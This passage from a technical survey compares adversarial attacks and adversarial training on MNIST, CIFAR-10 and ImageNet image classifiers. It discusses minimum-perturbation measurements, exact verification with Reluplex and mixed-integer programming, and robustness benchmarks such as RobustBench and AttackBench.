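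Carlini–Wagner and DDN give ratios of 5.1 and 4.7. Their distances differ by less than 7% on either network, so the roughly fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 depends little on which of the two attacks a researcher uses.

### Three attacks, three answers on MNIST

The MNIST results are much less clear-cut:

| Attack | Success without a limit (%), natural | PGD-trained | Mean ℓ2 distance, natural | PGD-trained | Accuracy at 1.5 (%), natural | PGD-trained |
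| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.396 | 2.081 | 42.1 | 73.0 |
| DeepFool | 75.4 | 91.6 | 1.969 | 4.959 | 81.8 | 93.1 |
| DDN | 100.0 | 99.6 | 1.424 | 1.844 | 45.2 | 69.9 |
| Best of three | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.378 | 1.692 | 40.8 | 67.3 |

Carlini–Wagner finds slightly smaller perturbations than DDN on the naturally trained network, but on the PGD-trained network its perturbations are on average 13% larger than DDN's. DDN's mean excludes the 0.4% of images on which it failed, but so few failures are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A researcher who compared the two attacks only on the naturally trained network would therefore have chosen the weaker one for testing the PGD-trained network.

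The apparent benefit of adversarial training also depends on the attack. The next table adds a third network from the same experiment, which Rony and colleagues trained on DDN adversarial examples with ℓ2 perturbations up to 2.4. All increases are relative to the naturally trained network.

| Attack | Increase in mean distance, PGD-trained | Increase in median distance, PGD-trained | Gain in accuracy at 1.5, PGD-trained | Increase in mean distance, DDN-trained |
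| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini–Wagner | 49% | 49% | 31 points | 80% |
| DeepFool | 152% | 131% | 11 points | 100% |
| DDN | 29% | 32% | 25 points | 75% |
| Best of three | 23% | 31% | 27 points | 78% |

PGD training increased the mean distance to an adversarial example by 49% when measured with the Carlini–Wagner attack, but by only 23% when measured with the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image. Compared with the best single attack, combining the attacks in this way reduces the mean distance by only 1% on the naturally trained network but by 8% on the PGD-trained one. On the PGD-trained network, each attack evidently missed smaller perturbations that another attack found.

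Of the attacks, DeepFool shows the largest benefit from adversarial training when measured by mean perturbation size, and the smallest when measured by accuracy at 1.5. It rarely finds a perturbation as small as 1.5 on either network, so both accuracies are high and close together. But its mean includes the very large perturbations it needed on the PGD-trained network.

The attacks give much closer results on the DDN-trained network, where the increase is between 75% and 80% for Carlini–Wagner, DDN and the best of three. The disagreement between Carlini–Wagner and DDN therefore comes from something about the PGD-trained MNIST network, rather than from adversarial training in general.

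### Why DeepFool succeeds more often on the PGD-trained network

On MNIST, DeepFool succeeds more often on the PGD-trained network (91.6%) than on the naturally trained one (75.4%), but the extra successes come from very large perturbations, with a mean of 4.96, almost three times the best-of-three mean. Within a limit of 1.5, DeepFool fools the PGD-trained network less often, leaving 6.9% of images misclassified compared with 18.2% on the naturally trained network.

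When perturbation size is unlimited, a failure reflects the attack's search and not the image's robustness. DeepFool more often failed to find an adversarial example within its 100 steps on the naturally trained network than on the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed, with success rates of 99.3% for natural training and 95.6% for PGD training, so the failures don't depend consistently on the type of training.

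DeepFool's mean perturbation size on the naturally trained MNIST network also covers only the three quarters of images on which the attack succeeded. Rony and colleagues reduced this problem for the median by assigning each failure a worst-case value, the distance from the image to a uniform grey one. The resulting median is 2.29, compared with a mean of 1.97.

### A stronger attack reverses the result

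Two years later, Pintor and colleagues tested their FMN attack and four others on the same kinds of MNIST network. These are the median ℓ2 distances with the best settings for each image:

| Attack | Naturally trained | PGD-trained | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.49 | 4.22 | +183% |
| DDN | 1.46 | 1.71 | +17% |
| FAB | 1.45 | 1.36 | −6% |
| Brendel and colleagues' attack | 1.43 | 1.34 | −6% |
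| FMN | 1.41 | 1.23 | −13% |

On the naturally trained network, the median distances from all five attacks are within 6% of each other. On the PGD-trained network they differ by a factor of more than three, and the results of the strongest attack suggest that PGD training made the network slightly easier to fool in ℓ2. The 23% increase in the earlier experiment was therefore probably an artefact of the three attacks available. (The median there rose from 1.39 to 1.83.) Each distance is an upper bound, so the true median for the PGD-trained network is at most 1.23. The true median for the naturally trained network could also be lower than 1.41, but a large error is unlikely because all five attacks gave similar values.

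Mądry and colleagues originally reported that their MNIST network kept good accuracy against PGD even with an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 4.5. The FMN attack found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 1.23 for about half of the test images.

The measured perturbation size depends largely on how long and how carefully an attack searches. On the PGD-trained network, Carlini–Wagner's median perturbation size was 2.11 in Rony's experiment, which allowed up to 10,000 steps for each value of c. It was 4.22 in Pintor's, which allowed at most 250. On the naturally trained network, the shorter search raised the median only from 1.41 to 1.49.

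The choice of attack settings also matters more on the PGD-trained network. When Pintor and colleagues used one group of settings for all images instead of the best for each, FAB's median ℓ1 distance rose from 6.60 to 8.66 on the naturally trained network and from 3.08 to 225.7 on the PGD-trained one. A researcher using FAB with shared settings would conclude that PGD training had made the network 26 times as robust in ℓ1, whereas the same attack with settings chosen for each image suggests that training made it about half as robust.

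### Training in one norm, testing in another

Mądry and colleagues trained their network against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, so an ℓ2 test measures something it never learned. FMN's medians in all four norms show how much this matters:

| MNIST network | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naturally trained | 7 | 5.57 | 1.41 | 0.134 |
| PGD-trained in ℓ∞ | 9 | 2.95 | 1.23 | 0.339 |
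| DDN-trained in ℓ2 | 15 | 12.04 | 2.50 | 0.226 |

PGD training multiplied the ℓ∞ distance by 2.5 and roughly halved the ℓ1 distance. The DDN-trained network has larger distances than the naturally trained one in every norm, but its ℓ∞ distance is much smaller than the PGD-trained network's. Each adversarially trained network has the larger distance of the two in the norm it was trained for, and Rony and colleagues' comparison in ℓ2 favoured their own DDN-trained network. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where FMN's median ℓ2 distance is 0.61 for the PGD-trained network and 0.91 for the DDN-trained one, and its median ℓ∞ distances are 0.032 and 0.024.

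The first layer of the PGD-trained MNIST network may explain its odd behavior. Mądry and colleagues found that this layer uses only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. The layer in effect produces three copies of the image in which every pixel below some threshold becomes zero. Changing a pixel that is more than 0.3 below the threshold has no effect on the output if the change stays within the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can change a few pixels by more than that, enough to push them over the threshold.

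Such a layer also obstructs the search, because the slope of the filter's output is zero below the threshold and the gradient doesn't show that a larger change to the pixel would matter. This is a form of gradient masking, and it fits Pintor and colleagues' suggestion that flat regions around the original images hinder the first steps of an attack on such networks.

### Images far from the training data

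An adversarially trained network resists attacks better on some images than on others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, asked whether it resists less on images unlike those it was trained on. They compared images by their features, the values that one of a network's later layers computes for an image. They measured a test image's distance from the training set as the average ℓ2 distance between its features and those of the five most similar training images.

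They then ran an ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on networks trained by Mądry's method, counting only images that the network had classified correctly. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), the success rate tended to rise with distance from the training set. The trend appeared whether they measured distance using features from a naturally or an adversarially trained network, so it doesn't come only from the attacked network's own features.

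Zhang and colleagues also compared the datasets. The attack succeeded on 6.4% of images for Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% for MNIST and 37.9% for CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 test images were on average the furthest from their training set. But there were only three datasets, and the perturbation limits differed (0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10). Fashion-MNIST images were also slightly further from their training set than MNIST images, but the attack succeeded on fewer of them.

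The experiment did not include the same attack on a naturally trained network as a control. A control would probably have shown little at these limits, since attacks on naturally trained networks succeed for nearly every image, whatever its distance. Comparing the smallest successful perturbations could show whether naturally trained networks follow the same trend.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues reduced the contrast of MNIST digits and sometimes brightened them slightly. The network still classified at least 98% of the altered digits correctly, but the attack's success rate rose from 9.7% to as much as 99.95%. They called such images blind spots and attributed the attack's higher success rate to a lack of similar training images. But they found that the altered digits were hardly any further from the training set than the originals, so distance as they measured it can't explain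 the increase.

The thresholds in the network's first layer offer a simpler explanation. The background of an MNIST digit has the value 0, and the alterations turn it grey. Adding the perturbation limit to the new background value gives the highest value that an attack can give a background pixel:

| Background value | Perturbation limit | Highest reachable value | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
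| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% and 94.85% (two versions) |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 99.55% |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The success rate rises steadily with the highest reachable value, and the paper's four remaining combinations fit the same order. One would expect this if the network had learned thresholds just above 0.3, the largest value a background pixel could reach during training. A slightly grey background does not change the label but lets the attack push pixels over the threshold. This applies only to MNIST, and the trend with distance on CIFAR-10 needs a different explanation.

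### What else differs between the networks

In Rony and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the naturally trained network has 28 layers and the PGD-trained one has 34. Their DDN-trained network is a better match because it has the same architecture as the naturally trained one. Under the best of three attacks, its mean distance is 0.860, which is 6.7 times that of the naturally trained network. It had 30 extra rounds of training, but these were the adversarial training that the comparison is meant to test.

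Architecture can change the ranking of attacks even without adversarial training. On a small, naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, the mean distance was 0.148 for DDN and 0.154 for Carlini–Wagner. On the larger naturally trained network, the order was reversed, with 0.143 for DDN and 0.134 for Carlini–Wagner. The order reverses again on the PGD-trained network, but the training method is only one possible cause.

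How the attacks are set up can also bias the comparison. Rony and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner settings from the original paper, which were chosen on naturally trained networks. This puts the attack at a disadvantage on adversarially trained networks, where the best constants tend to be higher. DDN is at a disadvantage on naturally trained networks because it rounds its images.

Most of these comparisons also use only one network of each kind. Testing more images makes the measured distance for that network more precise, but it doesn't show how much the result would change after retraining from a different random start. Retraining might erase a difference of a few percent between attacks, but it is unlikely to erase a fivefold increase.

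### Closer matches in newer experiments

Cinà and colleagues' tests of σ-zero include two unusually similar CIFAR-10 networks. They share a 28-layer architecture, and the naturally trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.8%, while the adversarially trained one, from Xu and colleagues, has 93.7%. The table gives the median number of changed colour values and the success rate with at most 24 changed values, after 1,000 steps.

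| Attack | Median, natural | Median, adversarially trained | Ratio | Success within 24 (%), natural | Adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDPGD | 27 | 69 | 2.6 | 41.7 | 25.3 |
| FMN | 7 | 30 | 4.3 | 96.0 | 44.4 |
| Brendel and colleagues' attack, from a misclassified image | 7 | 15 | 2.1 | 97.5 | 69.5 |
| σ-zero | 5 | 11 | 2.2 | 99.2 | 79.6 |

Measured with σ-zero, fooling the adversarially trained network takes 2.2 times as many changes as fooling the naturally trained one. The ratio is nearly twice as large with FMN, which needs almost as few changes as σ-zero on the naturally trained network but far more on the adversarially trained one. With a limit of 24 changes, σ-zero's success rate is 3 points higher than FMN's on the naturally trained network and 35 points higher on the adversarially trained one. FMN is the strongest attack in the MNIST ℓ2 comparison but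 one of the weaker ones here, so an attack that does well in one norm may be a poor choice in another.

Shorter runs widen the gap between the networks further. With 100 steps and no limit on perturbation size, FMN succeeds on 98.9% of images for the naturally trained network and 68.9% for the adversarially trained one. With 1,000 steps, it succeeds on 100% for both. A short run can therefore make it look as though an adversarially trained network classifies some images correctly under any perturbation.

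On ImageNet, clean accuracy distorts the same comparison. σ-zero changes a median of 5 values to fool a naturally trained ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network) and 0 to fool an adversarially trained one. The median of 0 means the adversarially trained network mislabelled at least half of the test images without any perturbation. The paper lists its clean accuracy as 64.0%, which is inconsistent with this median. The success rate within 24 changed values is also higher on the adversarially trained network, at 86.2% against 82.6%. If half of its images were wrong from the start, the attack succeeded on at most 72% of the rest, compared with about 77% for the naturally trained network, whose listed clean accuracy is 76.5%. On that assumption, the adversarially trained network is harder to fool once the initial errors are left out.

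Many recent evaluations include no naturally trained network. All 30 networks in Scionis and colleagues' 2026 benchmark are defended, so the benchmark can rank them but can't measure what adversarial training adds.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested both naturally and adversarially trained networks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026). They ran three ℓ1 attacks (APGD, FMN and SLIDE, a variant of PGD that changes only some of the values at each step) with limits of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly. They then capped how much any single value could change, to find out whether the attacks depend on a few large changes.

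On naturally trained networks, each of the 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset had a perturbation cap of 32/255 or less that preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. On adversarially trained networks, the effect of a cap varied more across attacks and networks, and Shirian and colleagues conclude that no single cap suits all cases. A cap chosen on naturally trained networks could therefore weaken an attack on an adversarially trained one and make the benefit of adversarial training look larger.

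Their results again show that the more successful attack can depend on the architecture. On a naturally trained ResNet-50, APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images and SLIDE on 86.3%. On a naturally trained vision transformer, SLIDE succeeded on 71.1% and APGD on 63.5%. APGD's rate on the transformer rose to 67.3% when a cap of 4/255 was added, although the cap ruled out most of the perturbations previously allowed. Every perturbation that meets the cap was also allowed without it, so APGD's original run had missed adversarial examples within its limit, even on a naturally trained network.

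## Exact calculation of the smallest perturbation on small networks

An adversarial example may exist even when an attack fails to find one. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image x and a distance δ, and either finds an image within δ of x that the network mislabels or proves that there is none. Proofs take far more computation than attacks, so the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example is known mainly for small networks.

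### Binary search with proofs

Researchers can use a verifier in the same kind of binary search that they use with a fixed-limit attack. The upper end of the range is the distance to the closest known adversarial example, which an attack can supply. The lower end starts at 0 and is the largest distance within which the verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, stopped once the range was narrower than 0.001. If the attack's example is at 0.042 and the true minimum is 0.0385, this takes six runs:

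| Run | Distance tested | Result | Remaining range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0210 | none exists | 0.0210 to 0.0420 |
| 2 | 0.0315 | none exists | 0.0315 to 0.0420 |
| 3 | 0.0368 | none exists | 0.0368 to 0.0420 |
| 4 | 0.0394 | example found | 0.0368 to 0.0394 |
| 5 | 0.0381 | none exists | 0.0381 to 0.0394 |
| 6 | 0.0387 | example found | 0.0381 to 0.0387 |

A proof covers every smaller distance too, so the search can't miss the true minimum as it can with an attack.

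### Encoding ReLU units

Most verifiers target networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The rest of the network before softmax is usually linear, and so are the ℓ∞ limit and the condition that a wrong logit exceeds the correct one. For a given combination of active and inactive units, a verifier therefore only has to solve a set of linear equations and inequalities, which is fast. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units.

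*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier designed to avoid going through these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. The verifier represents each unit by two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and at first does not require them to satisfy the unit's activation function. It then repairs the violations one at a time. In the paper's worked example, a network has one input and two hidden units. The first unit receives the input, the second receives its negative, and the network's output is the sum of the units' outputs. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

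| Step | Input | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Raise the output to 0.5 through unit 1 | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Make unit 1 consistent | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Match the input to unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Match unit 2 to the input | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

Every condition now holds, and Reluplex got there without assuming that any unit was active or inactive. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two branches, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. To prove that no solution exists, it must reach a contradiction in every branch.

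A split also narrows the values that other units can take. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to fix the states of all the rest. Even so, one proof about a 300-unit network for aircraft collision avoidance took 548,496 splits and 50 hours. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

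Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, expressed the choice of state as a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a unit's incoming value x lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u. Its output y then has to satisfy

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

The first and last conditions force y = x when a = 1, and the second and third force y = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver for problems with whole-number variables does the search. On small MNIST networks, this method was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex for perturbations measured in ℓ∞.

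An incomplete verifier saves time by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. For l = −2, u = 3 and x = 0, the conditions then allow any output from 0 to 1.2, although the real unit outputs 0. A proof under these looser conditions still holds for the network, because they allow every output the network can produce. However, the verifier may fail to prove that a robust image is robust. In Tjeng and colleagues' tests on small MNIST networks, the best ℓ∞ lower bound from such methods was less than half the true smallest distance. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman and colleagues, 2019) pairs a lower bound of this kind with an upper bound from PGD, which gives a range containing the smallest distance but not its exact value.

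### Why the cost grows

A unit needs the variable a only if its incoming value can be either positive or negative within the perturbation limit. Suppose the incoming value is x₁ − x₂ + 0.3 and both pixels have the value 0.5. With a limit of 0.1, the incoming value lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the unit is always active. With a limit of 0.2, it lies between −0.1 and 0.7, so the unit is unstable and the solver may have to consider both states. Larger limits make more units unstable.

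Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable units on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.1. Two of the networks below used certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack finds.

| Network | ReLU units | Unstable units (mean) | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
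| Small convolutional, PGD-trained | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Larger convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |

The PGD-trained network took 39 times as long as the other network with the same architecture, and three times as long as one with ten times as many units.

In ℓ0, the number of possible sets of changed pixels also grows quickly. A 784-pixel image of a digit has 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier for this norm that completed proofs for 99.8% of the candidate images at a limit of three pixels and 86.6% at five. The time limit was usually half an hour per image.

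### The exact gain from adversarial training

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to measure the effect of adversarial training without relying on an attack. They trained a 3-layer MNIST network with about 20,000 weights, fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy, and adversarially trained a second version with Mądry and colleagues' method. For each of ten arbitrarily chosen test images, they targeted all nine wrong labels, which gives 90 cases per network and norm. They started each binary search for the smallest perturbation from the result of a Carlini–Wagner attack. For ℓ1, they had to write every absolute value using a ReLU, |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, which adds 784 units and slows the search.

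The table covers the cases that Reluplex finished.

| Network and norm | Cases finished | Mean distance, Carlini–Wagner | Mean distance, exact | Average improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Natural, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

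(The last column is apparently an average of the improvements in individual cases, so it differs from the improvement in the means.)

In ℓ∞, Carlini–Wagner came within about 12% of the true minimum on average, on both networks. In many cases, though, the minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. For a digit 9 on the PGD-trained network, the gaps ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target. The attack had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. A small first step towards the true minimum was enough to correct this, but random first steps helped little.

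Carlini and colleagues take the small average gap as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no gradient-based attack can do much better than PGD. The large individual gaps are evidence against it, since they show that an attack can miss much closer adversarial examples even on a tiny network, and that random restarts may not find them.

The gain from adversarial training depends on which cases go into the average:

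| Cases compared in ℓ∞ | Natural | PGD-trained | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All finished cases (38 and 81), exact | 0.038 | 0.193 | 5.1 |
| The 35 cases finished on both networks, exact | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |
| The same 35 cases, Carlini–Wagner | 0.042 | 0.180 | 4.3 |
| All 90 cases, Carlini–Wagner | 0.063 | 0.219 | 3.5 |

The first ratio is too high because it compares different cases. Reluplex finished 46 cases on the PGD-trained network alone, and their mean distance works out at about 0.214, well above the 0.165 of the shared cases. Carlini and colleagues therefore report the ratio for the 35 shared cases. (They word it as an improvement "by an average of 423%", but a rise from 0.039 to 0.165 is an increase of 323%.)

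The 35 cases are not typical either. On the natural network, their mean Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.042, compared with 0.063 for all 90 cases, so Reluplex mostly finished the cases with close adversarial examples. For these 35 cases, the attack's ratio is almost the same as the exact ratio. If the attack was about as accurate on the unfinished cases, the gain over all 90 is closer to 3.5 than to 4.2.

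In 7 of the 35 cases, the smallest perturbation shrank after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. These are distances to one particular wrong label, so the distance to the nearest wrong label may still have grown for these images.

For the shared cases, the exact distances show that adversarial training does more than make attacks fail. No attack can find an example for the same image and target that is closer by more than the search's tolerance of 0.001. However, the proof covers only ten images and one pair of small networks. The 35 cases also carry less information than 35 separate images would, because when the attack did badly on one target for an image, it often did badly on the others.

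It is also unclear why Reluplex finished more than twice as many cases on the PGD-trained network. Carlini and colleagues found no significant difference between the networks in how many units changed state between the original image and the adversarial example. But that count leaves out units that could change state elsewhere within the perturbation limit, which also add to the computation Reluplex has to do.

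### How many adversarial examples PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues went from a few images to all 10,000 in the MNIST test set. For each image, they determined whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed perturbation limit. For five combinations of network and limit, they got an answer for every image, which gives the exact error rate under attack. The PGD-trained network has two hidden layers of 200 units, and the others are small convolutional networks with certified training, each trained for the limit shown. The last column, calculated from their error rates, shows how often PGD failed to find an adversarial example when the network had classified the original image correctly and one existed within the limit.

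| Training and ℓ∞ limit | Error, no attack (%) | Error under PGD (%) | Exact error (%) | Missed by PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 12% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 11% |
| Certified, 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 18% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 21% |
| Certified, 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 43% |

On the PGD-trained network, PGD missed 71 vulnerable images in 10,000, so it overstated robust accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points (90.97% instead of 90.26%). At a limit of 0.4, it overstated robust accuracy by almost ten points. The missed images were mostly those whose smallest perturbation lies just inside the limit. The comparison contains no naturally trained network, so it doesn't measure the gain from adversarial training.

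The largest network tested had 107,496 units. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images, but this network had undergone certified training and mislabelled 73% of the images before any attack.

### Verified accuracy and accuracy under attack

For larger networks, researchers report verified accuracy, the share of images that a verifier can prove robust within a time limit. True robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under attack. On adversarially trained networks, this range is often so wide that it gives almost no information about the true value.

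In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained 7-layer convolutional networks with PGD and allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds per image. Accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel images, and ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to the same size.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy under attack (%) | Verified accuracy (%) |
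| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.34 | 0.0 |

The verified figures cover only the first 500 test images, so the two columns are not strictly comparable, but sampling error can't explain a 72-point gap.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) found the same even on MNIST. Its PGD-trained network kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 0.1, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues had settled all 10,000 images at the same limit for a 400-unit network.

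A network with low verified accuracy may still be robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that complete verifiers often find PGD-trained networks robust on images that common incomplete verifiers fail to certify. On small networks, better verifiers have also narrowed the gap between verified accuracy and the upper bound set by attacks. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), Zhou, Brix and colleagues verified 75.5% of images for a small adversarially trained MNIST network at a limit of 0.3. The upper bound was 76.5%, and another setting of their verifier reached it. On a somewhat larger CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, they raised verified accuracy from an earlier verifier's 47.5% to 54.5% by proving robustness the network already had. The upper bound there was 65.0%.

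Certified training almost closes the gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy, but the resulting network is less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network that Melis and colleagues trained this way had 68.39% accuracy under attack and 65.08% verified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 79.21%, compared with 88.67% for the PGD-trained network. At 8/255, certified training lowered clean accuracy by 20 points.

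To prove that adversarial training helps, verified accuracy on the adversarially trained network only has to exceed the naturally trained network's accuracy under attack, even if the gap remains. Each adversarial example found on the naturally trained network proves that it fails on that image, and at the usual CIFAR-10 limits attacks find one for nearly every image, so its accuracy is close to zero. De Palma's network does not meet even this standard, because its verified accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%. The evidence for its robustness therefore still comes entirely from attacks.

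### What size of network verifiers handle

Verifiers have become much faster on the networks that Reluplex handled. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes one that verified 139 properties of the 300-unit collision-avoidance networks in under three minutes total.

The annual verification competition now includes far larger image classifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists tasks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and an ImageNet network with 138 million. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because the CIFAR-100 networks had certified training and some of the ImageNet tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. The competition's vision transformers, trained mainly with PGD, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the perturbation limit for them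 is 1/255. Success rates in the competition are not robust accuracies, because the teams that propose the tasks remove many images that are easy to verify or attack.

Rounding limits what any of these proofs guarantee. Most verifiers model a network in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds after every operation. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee correct results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes an MNIST network, deliberately built to exploit this weakness, that labels 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. The verifiers tested on such networks did not cover every environment where the networks might run. In an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly for images very close to a class boundary, and its effect is far too small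 to explain a fourfold increase in the smallest perturbation.

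## Benchmarks that run many attacks on many networks

Exact distances are available mainly for small networks, and most controlled experiments include only one network of each kind. Benchmarks are broader but less exact, because researchers run the same procedure on many networks or attacks. RobustBench ranks networks and AttackBench ranks attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis and colleagues, July 2026) combines attacks into ensembles and uses them to rank networks over the whole robustness curve.

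### RobustBench: one ensemble and one limit

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for networks that resist attack. Its maintainers run AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, on each network at a fixed perturbation limit, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, and rank the networks by robust accuracy. The leaderboard covers more than 120 networks, according to RobustBench. The maintainers also invite results from attacks designed for a particular network, so that they can list the best available estimate of each network's robust accuracy.

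A fixed ensemble of attacks can badly overestimate the robustness of a network that only makes its gradients hard to use. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, therefore accepts only networks that generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and don't run an optimisation while classifying. Most networks on the leaderboard are adversarially trained.

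The table gives the best CIFAR-10 network from each year in the ℓ∞ list as of February 2026. It leaves out 2022, when no network improved on the previous year's best. The first number in each architecture name is the number of layers, and the second is the width.

| Year | First author | Architecture | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Carmon | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
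| 2020 | Gowal | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2023 | Peng | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Robust accuracy rose by 14 points in five years, and clean accuracy rose too. Part of the gain comes from larger networks. The best robust accuracy among networks with Carmon's architecture is 67.73%, so about 8 of the 14 points were possible without a larger network. Several of the later methods also add computer-generated images to the training data. The leaderboard results are for complete training recipes, so they don't show how much each change contributed.

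Small differences in rank mean little. The top two networks are 0.6 points apart, and those in 16th and 17th place have the same robust accuracy. The measured accuracy also depends on which images are sampled. In a tutorial, Croce and colleagues attack Carmon's network on 50 images with only two of AutoAttack's four attacks and get a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 59.53% in the full evaluation. Two of the attacks can't be stronger than all four, so the lower figure probably comes from the small sample, since the standard error with 50 images is 7 points.

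A high rank also doesn't imply resistance to other kinds of image changes. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, a naturally trained network had an accuracy of 74.4%, while three adversarially trained networks from the collection had accuracies of 22.0% to 38.8%. Croce and colleagues note, however, that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

### AttackBench: one cap on computation

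New attacks usually come with a comparison that favours them, because their inventors choose the networks, the rival implementations and the number of steps. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues fixed all three. AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, which come from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, and lists 815 comparisons on nine networks. (The paper's breakdown, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, adds up to only 650.)

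Each dataset has one naturally trained network. The three other ImageNet networks are adversarially trained. The other four for CIFAR-10 are more varied:

- an adversarially trained network by Wang and colleagues
- a network by Stutz and colleagues, which combines adversarial training with confidence calibration
- a network with certified training
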